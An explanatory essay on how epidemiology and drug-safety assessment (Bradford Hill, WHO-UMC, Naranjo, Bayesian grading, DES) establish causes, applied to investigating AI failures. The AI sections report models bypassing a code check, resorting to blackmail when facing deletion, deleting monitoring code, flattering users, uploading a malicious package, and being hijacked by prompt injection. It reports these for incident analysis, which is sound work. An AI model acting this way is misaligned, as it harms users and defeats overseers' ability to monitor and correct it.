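# How drug safety, epidemiology and accident investigation establish causes without a known mechanism, and what carries over to AI failures

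## What it means to establish a cause without knowing the mechanism

Doctors, epidemiologists and accident investigators often have to identify the cause of a harm before anyone can explain how it led to the harm. When patients fall ill after taking a new medicine, or more workers die in one workshop of a factory than in the others, somebody has to decide what to change while the biology is still unclear. People who investigate AI failures face a similar difficulty, because they can often record what a system did in great detail but not explain why it did it.

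In *The Environment and Disease*, a January 1965 address to the Royal Society of Medicine's new section on workplace diseases, the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill treated causation as a practical problem and declined to discuss its philosophy. When an illness occurs together with some feature of the environment, such as a dust, he held that the decisive question for preventive medicine is whether changing that feature would change how often the illness occurs. Finding out how the change has its effect may take a great deal of research, and doctors need not always wait for that research before they act. Sometimes they will have to work out the whole chain of causes between the feature and the illness, and sometimes knowing a few links will be enough.

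Bradford Hill never defined a causal effect, though a later commentary, *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, suggests that he had a counterfactual idea in mind. On that idea, A causes B if B would have happened less often, or not at all, had A been absent and everything else stayed the same. To test whether dust harms workers' lungs, epidemiologists would ideally compare the workers with the same workers over the same years without the dust. Nobody can observe that, so much of the craft in epidemiology goes into finding a fair substitute. The comparison doesn't require knowing how dust acts on lungs.

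### The basic terms

Hill's own outstanding example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. The *exposure*, or suspected cause, was work there. (With an AI system, it might be an instruction, a tool or an update.) The *background rate* is how often the outcome occurs without the exposure. At the national death rates of the time, about one death from lung cancer would have been expected in this group between 1929 and 1938, but there were sixteen. There were also eleven deaths from cancer of the nasal sinuses, where less than one was expected. Death rates from other cancers and other causes were close to the national rates, and all the excess deaths were among people who worked in the chemical processes.

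The refinery had made changes in 1923, long before anyone recognised a special hazard. No man who started work after that year developed nasal cancer, and lung cancer was no more common among these men than expected. The cancer risk had changed along with the refinery, although nobody had identified the substance responsible. Hill doubted that any of his listeners would hesitate to call this proof of a grave industrial hazard.

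A *mechanism* is the set of parts and processes by which a cause produces its effect. In 1854 the London physician John Snow linked cholera to polluted water without knowing the mechanism. He found 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of a company that supplied grossly polluted water, against 5 per 10,000 among customers of a rival with cleaner water. The mechanism involves a bacterium carried in the water, and Robert Koch's work on it came some thirty years later. Austin Bradford Hill judged that the delay made Snow's case harder to defend against his critics but did not really weaken it.

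A *confounder* is a third factor, linked to both exposure and outcome, that can make them look causally related. Smokers in the 1960s died of coronary thrombosis at up to twice the rate of non-smokers, and it was easy to imagine that they also took less exercise or ate differently, and that these habits did some of the damage. Lung cancer was much harder to explain away. Smokers died of it at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and a hidden habit with that much influence would have to follow cigarette smoking so closely that somebody ought to have spotted it. (The strength of an association is one of nine viewpoints from which Hill proposed to examine it before inferring a cause.)

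The claims so far have been *general causal claims*, which are claims that an exposure changes how often an outcome occurs in a population or a system. A *single-case causal claim* is that the exposure caused one particular event. *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019), the World Health Organization's manual for people who review suspected vaccine injuries, calls the two corresponding questions "Can it?" and "Did it?". For example, RotaShield is a rotavirus vaccine that the United States licensed in 1998. Investigators made a general claim about it when they found that healthy infants under twelve months old had a higher risk of intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, after vaccination. Whether the vaccine caused the obstruction in one particular infant is a single-case question, which is harder to answer because some infants develop the condition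 without any vaccine.

WHO warns that a single report can seldom settle a "Did it?" question, which asks whether a drug or vaccine caused a particular patient's illness. The exceptions tend to be cases where the cause itself can be detected in the patient. If a child develops meningitis after a mumps vaccine that contains the live Urabe strain, and a laboratory finds that strain in the fluid around the child's brain and spine, then the vaccine caused the meningitis.

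Where there is no such trace, a general finding gives at best a probability for the single case. About fifteen of the refinery's sixteen lung-cancer deaths were beyond the number expected. If nothing else set these people apart, the chance that the refinery caused any one of the sixteen deaths was roughly fifteen in sixteen. From 1948 to 1956 there were 48 such deaths where 10 were expected, and the same calculation gives a chance of about four in five. Neither figure identifies which of the dead would have developed lung cancer anyway.

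### Four causal claims

People who disagree about the cause of a failure are sometimes defending different claims. Imagine a company whose AI agent has occasionally deleted customers' files since the company rewrote its instructions. Someone who blames the new instructions could mean any of the following:

1. The exposure raises the rate of failure. Deletions are more frequent under the new instructions than under the old ones.
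2. The exposure caused this failure. This customer's files would still exist if the company had left the instructions alone.
3. The exposure was one contributor among several. The instructions did harm only because the agent also had permission to delete and nobody had made a backup.
4. The exposure works by such-and-such a process. The new wording leads the agent to class old files as clutter.

The claim about rates is enough to justify *restricting* an exposure. The American advisory committee on vaccines voted in October 1999 to stop recommending RotaShield for infants because of its association with bowel obstruction, and the company in the example could use the same kind of evidence to justify restoring the old instructions. How much evidence a restriction needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Hill would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence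 and replaced a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, but he would have wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fats and sugar that they like. He still insisted that the scientific verdict should not depend on its practical consequences. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* argues that later readers turned his viewpoints into a checklist and largely ignored what his address said about policy.

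Compensating someone requires showing that the cause produced the harm in her particular case, or having a rule for what probability is enough instead. A customer who lost her files wants to know what caused her own loss, and a raised rate of loss leaves open that she was one of the few who would have lost them anyway. This is one reason insurers have begun to take an interest in individual cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that insurers encourage or provide a thorough investigation as part of the claims process, starting with the logs and a reconstruction of what the system received.

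Someone who wants to *redesign* the system will ask about contributors. Hill thought several causes were generally more likely than one. In the example, the instructions, the permission and the lack of a backup each pass the counterfactual test, because removing any one of them would have saved the customer's files. Calling one of them "the" cause is therefore partly a choice about where to intervene. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes the same point about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. If an agent reads a malicious web page and sends private data to a stranger, the developer can filter incoming text better and somebody else can block the page, without first agreeing on which factor was the real cause.

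The claim about process matters most when someone has to predict what will happen in new conditions. The nickel refinery had become safer, but with no substance identified, the owner of a different plant could not know which step to avoid. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar problem in AI, where a company catches its model deleting code that monitors the model's actions. If the model mistook the code for a source of delay, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately subverting the monitoring, it will probably find a way around the filter, and the company needs something sturdier and more expensive. Both explanations fit the deletion equally well and differ only in what they imply will happen once the filter is in place.

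Even when the mechanism is known, the claim about rates is still needed. An engineer may understand exactly how a planted instruction could hijack an agent but have no idea whether this accounts for one failure in ten or one in a million.

### An AI failure as an object of investigation

A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks a candidate at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore end well on one run and badly on the next, even though nothing has changed. In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a code library and then save its work. The new check blocked the save because the library was full of old errors. The model could either correct the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check, and it bypassed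 the check in 13% of runs.

At a failure rate of 13 percent, an investigator who repeats the task ten times has about one chance in four of seeing no failure (0.87^10 ≈ 0.25). A single run therefore can't rule out a suspected cause, or show that an update caused a failure that followed it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of AI models into a systematic part and a part that varies from run to run. An exposure could presumably increase either part, but an increase in the varying part will be harder to trace to a cause.

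The rate also depends on much besides the model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The prompt told the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate was 18%. The large drop from removing one sentence answers Hill's question for that setting, though the remaining 18% needs another explanation.

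An AI system's failures can also depend on its context and tools. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that usually gives accurate advice based on a customer's order history, but gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests cuts off its access to the records. Anyone who examined only the model would miss the cause. Failures can depend on the model's version too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues report OpenAI's tentative explanation that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the flattery in combination. If so, someone who tested the changes one at a time could have found no problem with any of them.

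The AI investigator has one advantage over the refinery's doctors. A developer has all of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, and can also record its internal activity. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that compares a model before and after a problematic round of further training and selects the internal features whose activity differs most. These features are candidates for parts of a mechanism, but nobody can yet tell from them why a model took a long series of actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that much work of this type has dealt with a single computation or stretch of reasoning, whereas an agent's failure may involve many steps and several tools.

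A developer can also replay a failure by running the system again from a saved state. Investigators have no real equivalent when a patient has died. Replay works only if someone kept the transcript and a copy of the files, and even then an outside website or service the agent used may have changed since.

### Two questions about one incident

Asking what caused an incident can mean asking what made the system act as it did, or whether its action caused the harm. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions is often useless for answering the other.

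So far, the law has dealt more with what caused the harm than with what caused the AI system to fail. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident counts as the cause of a harm if the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred, or would probably not have occurred, without it. Indirect causation also counts. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image wrongly and a physician relies on the analysis to make a wrong diagnosis, which harms the patient. Applying the test means asking what the physician would have concluded without the faulty analysis. She might have reached the right diagnosis from other findings, or she might have missed the disease anyway, and examining the model's weights would not show which. Why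 the system misread the image is a separate question. The cause may be its training data or an unfamiliar scanner, for example, and the physician's habits are irrelevant to it.

Investigators sometimes know what a model did but not why. Anthropic investigated an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, although there was clear evidence that it was the real internet. To test whether this mistaken belief explained the upload, the investigators altered the transcript to make it plainer that the setting was real and looked at what the model then did. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on this type of inquiry, starts from the premise that a worrying act does not by itself establish bad intent, since confusion can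 produce the same act.

Existing records only sometimes distinguish why an AI system failed from whether it caused the harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that some classification schemes sort incidents by why the system failed and others by what harm followed, and they consider both useful. On its reporting form, the European Commission asks what went wrong with the system and what the likely cause is. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks on its form whether the system directly caused the harm or contributed to it. A reporter could complete either form conscientiously without answering the other's question.

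To protect evidence about a system's behaviour, the AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in any way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes of an incident. The European Commission's draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations to look for. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. A company that wants to repair a faulty agent the same day therefore has to decide what evidence to save first.

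## Grading a single report of a suspected drug reaction

A doctor whose patient falls ill after taking a medicine can report the case to a drug-safety centre. She reports a *suspected* reaction, because an *adverse drug reaction* is a harmful effect caused by a medicine, and nobody has yet established whether this medicine caused this illness. Someone at the centre then has to judge whether it did, usually from little evidence. Few reactions occur with only one drug, there is seldom a diagnostic test, and doctors can rarely justify giving the drug again to see whether the illness returns.

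Regulators often require drug companies to make this judgement by a structured method, but no method is universally accepted, according to Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023) in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. They sort the methods into three groups. In the first, an expert weighs the whole case using some criteria. In the second, the assessor answers fixed questions that lead to a score or a grade. In the third, the assessor calculates a probability.

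### The six WHO-UMC categories

The best-known guide to expert judgement is the WHO-UMC system, whose name stands for the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. It has six categories. Four of them express how likely it is that the drug caused the event:

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After the patient stops the drug | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
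| Certain | Plausible | Disease or other drugs cannot explain the event | Plausible response | A specific event, and a satisfactory re-exposure if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs are unlikely explanations | Clinically reasonable response | None (re-exposure not necessary) |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear | None |
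| Unlikely | Makes a connection improbable but not impossible | Disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations | No criterion | None |

The other two categories are *Conditional* and *Unassessable*. A report is Conditional while the assessor is waiting for more data or examining them. It is Unassessable if the information is too scanty or contradictory to judge and nobody can add to it or check it.

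Timing is "reasonable" if nothing about it makes the drug an unlikely cause. To call it "plausible", the assessor needs a positive argument, in some detail, that the drug was involved. Suppose a patient develops a rash nine days after her first dose. Nothing about that delay makes the drug an unlikely cause, so the timing is reasonable. It becomes plausible if the assessor can add, for example, that an immune reaction to a new drug tends to take about that long. The same distinction applies to *dechallenge*, which means stopping the suspected drug and watching whether the event subsides. For a grade of Probable, the patient's recovery only has to make clinical sense, whereas for Certain it has to support the argument that the drug was involved.

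Most reports end up as Possible or Probable, so the assessor starts with whichever of the two fits her first impression and checks its criteria against the report. If the evidence looks stronger than that category requires, she tries the next category up, and if it looks weaker, the next one down, until she finds one that fits. The choice between Possible and Probable usually depends on whether another explanation is equally likely and whether anyone recorded what happened after the patient stopped the drug.

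Certain has one criterion that no other category has. The event must be a specific and objective medical disorder or a recognised pharmacological phenomenon. One example is grey baby syndrome, a dangerous reaction of newborns to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Another is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, when it comes immediately after a drug that the patient has had before. An event that is not specific in this sense can never be Certain, even after a positive *rechallenge*, in which the patient takes the drug again and the event returns. (A file that an AI agent has deleted would presumably fail the same test, since many things can lead to a deletion.)

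The guide does not explain this rule, but a plausible reason is that a headache that returns with the second course of a drug may have returned by coincidence, and nothing about the headache itself points to the drug. The guide says that very few reports will qualify as Certain, but that those few are especially valuable.

### The Naranjo scale

Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, replaced the overall impression with ten questions and a score. When Pradhan, Lavallée and colleagues (2023), in *Causality assessment of adverse drug reaction*, compared 21 assessment tools, they judged this one to be still the most comprehensive and easy to use. "Do not know" always scores nothing, and the other answers score as follows:

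| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Are there other causes that could have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
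| 6. Did it reappear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did the blood or other fluids contain the drug at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Did the patient react similarly to the same or a similar drug in the past? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

The total can range from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more means the reaction is definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. If the patient was taking several drugs, the assessor usually scores each one separately and attributes the reaction to the drug with the highest score. She still has to consider whether two drugs caused it together.

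According to LiverTox, an American government reference work on liver damage from drugs, the fifth question can be answered "No" only after a systematic and complete search for other causes. If the search was incomplete, the answer is "Do not know". The fourth question is more lenient. It can be answered "Yes" without any re-exposure if the link between drug and reaction is well known and there are clinical or ethical reasons not to repeat the drug.

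### One case graded both ways

Suppose a woman has normal liver tests before she starts a new prescription drug. Three weeks later, a routine blood test shows raised liver enzymes, which can come from a virus, alcohol, gallstones or many drugs. Her doctor looks for the usual causes, finds none and stops the drug. A month later, her enzymes are normal again. The drug's leaflet lists raised liver enzymes as a known reaction.

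Her case scores one point on the Naranjo scale for the previous reports, two for the order of events, one for the improvement, two for the absence of other causes and one for the laboratory result. The remaining questions score zero, so the total is 7, which falls in the "probable" range. The case is also "probable" under the WHO-UMC system.

If she takes the drug again and her enzymes rise again, the Naranjo scale adds two points, bringing the total to 9, which makes the reaction definite. Under WHO-UMC it is still only Probable, because the event is as nonspecific as before. The results differ because Naranjo adds up points, so a strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another, while WHO-UMC requires a report to meet every criterion of its category.

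The score also responds oddly to some changes in the case. If the rechallenge had been negative, she would have lost one point and scored 6, so the reaction would still be probable even though the drug had failed to reproduce it. If the drug were so new that nobody had reported the reaction before, a positive rechallenge would have taken her only to 8, short of definite. Drug-safety centres are mainly interested in reactions that nobody expected, so the WHO-UMC system gives previous knowledge a smaller role. And an assessor who thought the link between the drug and liver damage was well known could have awarded the two rechallenge points without a rechallenge, and called the reaction definite.

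LiverTox criticises the scale for omitting what matters most in liver cases, such as how long the damage took to appear, how quickly it healed and which diseases the doctor ruled out. The woman in the example would have scored the same two points for timing whether her enzymes had risen after a day or a year.

In real reports much of the information is missing. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,676 reactions that pharmacists had scored at a children's hospital in Kansas City. The pharmacists answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time to each of the questions about rechallenge, placebo, toxic concentration and change of dose. A report with all four unknown can score at most 8 points, which is too few to be rated definite. Only 25 of the 1,676 reactions scored as definite. The pharmacists answered "yes" 99.6%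 of the time when asked whether the event came after the drug, so nearly every report got the two points and the question hardly distinguished one report from another.

### Calculating a probability

Neither a Naranjo score nor a WHO-UMC category is a probability, even though both use the word "probable". Nothing in the scale implies that 8 points make the drug twice as likely a culprit as 4. *A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment* proposes to calculate the probability directly with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The calculation begins with the *prior odds* that the drug was responsible, before anyone considers the details of the case. The assessor then multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio* for each of five kinds of information about the case, one of which is the patient's history:

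posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the drug caused the event, divided by the probability of the same finding if something else did. A ratio of 1 means the finding doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

Some invented figures show how the method applies to the woman with raised liver enzymes. Suppose that enzymes rise in 3 of every 1,000 patients on her drug and in 2 of every 1,000 similar patients who don't take it. The drug then causes about one in three of the rises among its users, so the prior odds are 1 to 2. (The prior odds for the refinery's lung cancers between 1929 and 1938 would have been 15 to 1.) Suppose also that enzymes return to normal within a month in 80% of cases caused by the drug and 40% of other cases, a ratio of 2, and that tests for other causes come back negative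 in 90% of drug cases and 30% of the others, a ratio of 3. The posterior odds are ½ × 2 × 3, or 3 to 1, so the probability that the drug raised her enzymes is 75%.

If enzymes rise again on re-exposure in 60% of cases caused by the drug and by coincidence in 3% of the others, a positive rechallenge multiplies the odds by another 20, to 60 to 1. That is a probability of about 98%. The case would still count as Probable under the WHO-UMC system because a rise in enzymes is a nonspecific event.

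This method makes every assumption visible, so readers can replace any they disagree with. But the figures it needs are often unavailable, and each ratio has to allow for the findings already counted, or the same evidence counts twice. Hammad and colleagues note that both fixed questions and probability calculations have proved hard to apply reliably, and that expert judgement is still the most common approach.

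Since 2018, the drug-safety centre in Porto, Portugal, has used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, in place of its experts when they are busy (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*). In one case, a fifty-year-old man developed hives on the day he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and recovered after stopping it and receiving treatment. The network gave a probability of 83.15% that the expert would grade the case Probable. This figure is a forecast of the expert's opinion, not the probability that ciprofloxacin caused the hives, and the network may well reproduce any bias the expert has.

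The forecasts were fairly good. The expert agreed with 71.4% of the highest grades the network assigned and 87.3% of the Probable grades. Algarvio and colleagues add that when the network was wrong, its grade was always one below the expert's. That is hard to reconcile with the 71.4% figure, since any case wrongly given the highest grade must have been graded too high.

### How far assessors agree

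If the criteria work as intended, two people who read the same report should give it the same grade. Researchers usually measure their agreement with *kappa*, which allows for the matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two assessors agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two assessors who each called half of all reports "possible" and half "probable" at random would agree on about half of them. If two real assessors use the same split but agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. By one common convention, values between about 0.4 and 0.6 are "moderate" and values between about 0.2 and 0.4 are "fair".

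The Naranjo scale improved agreement between assessors in its original tests, but not in two later studies that compared it with expert judgement. In the original tests, which used published case reports, agreement between pairs of assessors (kappa) was 0.21 to 0.37 when they used their own judgement and 0.69 to 0.86 when they used the scale. The later results could differ because published case reports tend to be unusually complete, or because the first assessors knew the scale well.

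For *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (2011), Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues had seven assessors use the Naranjo scale to grade 40 suspected reactions that had brought children to hospital. The assessors' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.45. Several children had repeatedly developed fever and a shortage of white blood cells during chemotherapy. All seven assessors considered these reactions definite, but the scores fell short of the 9 points the scale requires for that grade. The group also complained that nobody had ever justified the number of points for each question.

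The group therefore turned the questions into a flowchart, the Liverpool tool. One early version rated 85% of the assessments as definite, which they considered too many, so they revised it until they were satisfied. The final version gave a kappa of 0.48 on the original 40 cases. On 40 new cases it gave 0.60, compared with 0.44 for Naranjo.

The two tools also produced very different grades. The seven assessors, who had also designed the Liverpool tool, made 280 assessments of the new cases with each tool. They graded the reaction as definite in 4 assessments with Naranjo and in 133 with the Liverpool tool. They used the same children's records both times, so the difference comes entirely from the tools, and no independent test can show which was nearer the truth.

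*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) tested the Liverpool tool with people who had not developed it. Four experienced assessors (a physician, a clinical pharmacologist and two pharmacists) graded 48 drug-event pairs from patients admitted to South African hospitals. For each case, two assessors chosen at random used the WHO-UMC categories and the other two used the Liverpool tool. With WHO-UMC, the two assessors agreed in 34 of the 48 cases, or 71%. They would have agreed by chance about 26% of the time, given how often they used each category, so kappa is roughly (0.71 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 0.61. With the Liverpool tool, they agreed in 22 cases, and kappa was 0.27.

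The comparison was not quite even, because all four assessors were used to grading by expert judgement but had met the Liverpool tool only in a training session with ten practice cases. The study also had few cases, so the 95% confidence intervals were wide (0.43 to 0.80 for WHO-UMC and 0.07 to 0.46 for the Liverpool tool). Still, the assessors' notes suggest some reasons for the Liverpool tool's poor result. The flowchart often led them past the question about rechallenge, so they ignored information that an expert would have used. The physician and the pharmacologist also answered the question about underlying disease differently from the two pharmacists. Naranjo and colleagues had the same problem in 1981, when their question about other causes produced the most disagreement. The answer to that question can change the score by three points, which can be enough to change the grade.

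Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, had one experienced pharmacist and three final-year pharmacy students grade 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital with ten methods. Agreement was low with every method, with kappa among the four assessors ranging from 0.15 to 0.36. WHO-UMC shared the highest value, while the Liverpool tool had 0.29 and Naranjo 0.20. The cases came from only 24 reports, some of which counted several times because they named several drugs or symptoms, so the study contains less independent evidence than 44 cases would suggest. It is hard to give a single reliability figure for any method, because results vary between studies. The WHO-UMC categories had a kappa of 0.61 in another hospital study, with different assessors and patients, compared with 0.36 in this one.

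Assessors can agree and still be wrong, since those with the same training can share the same mistake. Mouton and colleagues point out that a grade reflects the assessor's uncertainty about the evidence and is not a property of the reaction. They also mention the objection that agreement should not be pursued for its own sake, because disagreement between assessors is valuable information. If a physician and a pharmacist differ over whether a patient's HIV infection could explain her anaemia, a single agreed grade would hide the question that should be investigated.

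### What a grade can be used for

The WHO-UMC guide lists five things that standardised assessment cannot do. It cannot accurately measure how likely a connection is, tell valid cases from invalid ones, prove that the drug and the event are connected, work out how much the drug contributed, or turn uncertainty into certainty. By the guide's account, then, even a report graded Certain does not prove the connection.

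According to the guide, grading is worthwhile despite these limits because it reduces disagreement between assessors, sorts reports by how likely the connection seems, marks each report accordingly, and improves and teaches scientific evaluation. Varallo and colleagues make the more modest claim that a standard method divides the uncertainty into grades without reducing it. Someone who has thousands of reports to read and suspects a new reaction can then start with those in which the timing fits, the patient recovered after stopping the drug, and someone looked for other causes. Doctors can also use the criteria to see what to record when they write a report.

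How useful a grade is depends on the decision it informs. David Lane of the University of Minnesota lists clinical decisions, the discovery of new reactions, the study of drug effects in populations, and lawsuits among the uses of causality assessment. Murali and colleagues doubt that Naranjo scores help much with clinical decisions. A doctor will probably avoid a drug that may have nearly killed a child, whatever the score, and may well prescribe a drug again even if it definitely caused a mild rash. A court deciding on compensation is concerned with whether the drug harmed a particular person, which a grade cannot prove.

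To discover new reactions, Hammad and colleagues ask whether the drug causes the event in patients generally, and they treat individual reports as only part of the evidence. They propose that assessors weigh a positive rechallenge or a suggestive time of onset together with clusters of similar cases, study results, and a comparison of the number of events observed with the number expected without the drug.

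## When a handful of case reports is enough

Occasionally a few case reports are enough to establish that a drug causes a reaction. This can happen if the drug leaves a trace in the patient that nothing else could have left, or if the illness is so rare that several cases among the drug's users are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Traces that only the drug could leave

Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four types of reaction for which they think a single well-documented report can be convincing.

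One is a deposit of the drug itself. Triamterene, a drug that makes the body shed water, can crystallise in the urine and form kidney stones. A stone that consists mainly or entirely of triamterene could not have formed without the drug. If triamterene makes up only a small part of the stone, it may have settled on a stone the patient already had, in which case Aronson and Hauben call the drug an innocent bystander.

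The location or pattern of an injury can also point to the drug. When a cancer drug leaks out of a vein during an infusion, for example, it damages the tissue around the leak. But the location doesn't always show which part of the product caused the injury. A reaction at an injection site may come from an allergy to latex in the drug's container, so Aronson and Hauben suggest attributing such a reaction to the whole product rather than the drug alone.

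Doctors can reproduce some drug reactions with a test. Certain drugs make the skin sensitive to light. In a photopatch test, a doctor applies the drug to several patches of skin and shines ultraviolet light on some of them, and does the same with the base the drug is mixed in. If the skin reacts only where it received both drug and light, neither the light nor the base alone can explain the reaction. A negative result is less informative because the test misses some real reactions.

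The remaining type is an infection from the product. BCG consists of live bacteria, and a few patients have developed sepsis after treatment with it. The laboratory has to show that the patient has the same organism as the product, as it did for the child with meningitis after a mumps vaccine.

All four types depend on knowing part of the causal route. Doctors already understand how a stone blocks the flow of urine, so once a chemist has identified triamterene in the stone, they know most of the route. They don't need to know why this patient formed a stone when most people on the drug do not. The stone also answers the two causal questions in reverse of the usual order, because it shows first that the drug harmed this patient and therefore that the drug can cause this harm in general. It doesn't show how often the drug does so, and Aronson and Hauben say that measuring the risk still takes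 formal studies.

(A made-up customer number that appears in only one document would be a similar trace in an AI failure. If an agent repeats the number, it must have received the document, though the document could still be an innocent bystander to whatever the agent did wrong.)

### Events too rare for coincidence

Most drug reactions leave no such trace, so the argument has to rest on numbers. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a disease in which large areas of skin die and peel off. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* gives its background risk as 1.2 in a million. Suppose 25,000 people take a new drug and doctors find three cases among them. If the drug were harmless, the expected number would be 0.03.

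Begaud, Moride and colleagues (1994), in *False-positives in spontaneous reporting*, proposed using the Poisson distribution to work out how many reports coincidence could account for. This distribution gives the probability of seeing any particular number of independent rare events when the average number is known. For an average of 0.03, the probability of three or more cases is

1 − e^(−0.03) × (1 + 0.03 + 0.03²/2) ≈ 0.0000044

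or about 4.4 in a million. By the same reasoning as for the nickel refinery's cancers, the chance that the drug caused any one of the three cases is about 99% (2.97 ÷ 3), if nothing else sets these patients apart.

The result depends heavily on the background rate. Agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells, has a background risk of about 6 in a million. That is only five times the risk in the previous example, but the probability of three coincidental cases among 25,000 people rises more than a hundredfold, to about 1 in 2,000. Pathological gambling has a background risk of 1.1%, so 275 cases would be expected in a group that size without the drug, and three reports are no evidence that the drug causes it.

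Case reports are more convincing when the exposure is unusual too. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, discusses five patients who developed Fanconi syndrome, a kidney disorder, after taking degraded tetracycline. Few people take degraded tetracycline and few develop Fanconi syndrome, so Venning thought that five patients with both left no reasonable doubt that the drug was the cause.

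A drug may be harmless even if that many cases would be unlikely to occur by chance. The illness for which patients take the drug may itself cause the event. Anyone who checks enough drugs and diseases will also find unlikely coincidences, a problem that *False-positive results in pharmacoepidemiology and pharmacovigilance* (2017) discusses as multiple testing. If 1,000 harmless drugs have 25,000 users each and are checked against 100 diseases as rare as toxic epidermal necrolysis, there is more than a one in three chance that at least one of the 100,000 drug-disease pairs will reach three cases by luck.

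### Diethylstilbestrol and thalidomide

Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women between 1940 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage (National Cancer Institute, *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*). In the late 1960s, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston saw several young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Until 1966 the hospital had never recorded a vaginal cancer in a woman under fifty. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES during her pregnancy and wondered whether it was related to the cancer (UChicago Medicine, *The DES saga*, 2018).

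Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, compared eight patients with 32 women who did not have the cancer. For each patient, they chose four women born at the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all forty mothers about the drugs they had taken during pregnancy, and about bleeding, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 had.

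If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the seven mothers who took it were equally likely to be any seven of the forty. There are 18,643,560 ways to choose seven mothers from forty, and only eight of those groups consist entirely of patients' mothers. The probability of the result would therefore be 8 ÷ 18,643,560, or about 4 in 10 million.

This calculation ignores that each patient was matched with four other women. In seven of the eight groups of five mothers, exactly one had taken DES, and each time it was the patient's mother. The probability of it being the patient's mother all seven times by chance is (1/5)^7, or about 1 in 78,000. Both figures overstate the evidence somewhat, because the researchers came to suspect DES from what some of these same mothers had told them.

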